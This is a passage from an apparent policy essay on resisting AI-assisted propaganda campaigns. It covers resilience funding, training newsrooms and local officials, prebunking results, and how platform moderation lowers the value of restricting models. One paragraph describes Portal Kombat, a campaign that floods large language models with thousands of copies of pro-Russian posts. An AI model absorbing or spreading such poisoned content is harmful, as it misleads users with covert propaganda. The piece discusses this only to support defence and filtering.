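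Resilience may be less neglected than it was. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for "societal resilience". That phrase could cover much more than resistance to propaganda, and local election monitors may receive little of the money.

To build resilience against influence operations, Maristany de las Casas recommends training local authorities, newsrooms and civil society groups to recognise an operation, and agreeing in advance whom they should alert. A small town that can't watch social media all day could assign someone to watch on weekday afternoons, when Operation Overload posts most. Newsrooms can also prepare for the operation's stories, since it reuses accusations and even videos from earlier elections.

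Teaching the public to recognise manipulation is harder. In a 2022 experiment, Roozenbeek and colleagues showed YouTube users short videos about manipulation techniques, which improved their ability to recognise a technique by only about 5 per cent. Publicity can also help an influence operation. ISD advised in 2025 that people report on Operation Overload only if it gained real engagement, changed tactics or left enough data to help detect it. Reporting an operation's accounts privately to platforms avoids this problem, so public exposure is best kept for operations that already have an audience or whose sponsor people need to know about.

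IFTAS reports that Portal Kombat aims to flood large language models with pro-Russian content by spreading thousands of copies of each post. Training voters would not stop this propaganda, because it is written for machines. Only the companies that build those models, or the search tools those models use, can filter it out. An AI developer could still do this filtering even if it cannot see who runs its open-weight model.

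The usual reply to the resilience argument is that society needs both resilience and controls on models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as an addition to such controls. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle where additional money should go. Suppose an operation writes 100 equally effective posts, and blocking it from one closed model cuts its output by 18 per cent, as in the earlier worked example. If platforms do nothing, readers see 82 posts instead of 100. If platforms remove 73 per cent of posts before anyone reads them, readers see 22 instead of 27, so the same block keeps only 5 posts from readers rather than 18.

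Action by platforms therefore reduces the value of restricting models to limit volume. Closed providers and outside groups can still help each other by sharing information. A provider that catches an operator can give platforms a list of accounts they had missed, and a local newsroom that recognises a fake can give the provider a domain to search for. This is a good reason to keep funding investigators at AI companies even where refusals and bans achieve little. For operations that already run models on private machines, however, most new money should go to platforms' investigators, outside researchers and local newsrooms, because they can still find evidence of those operations.
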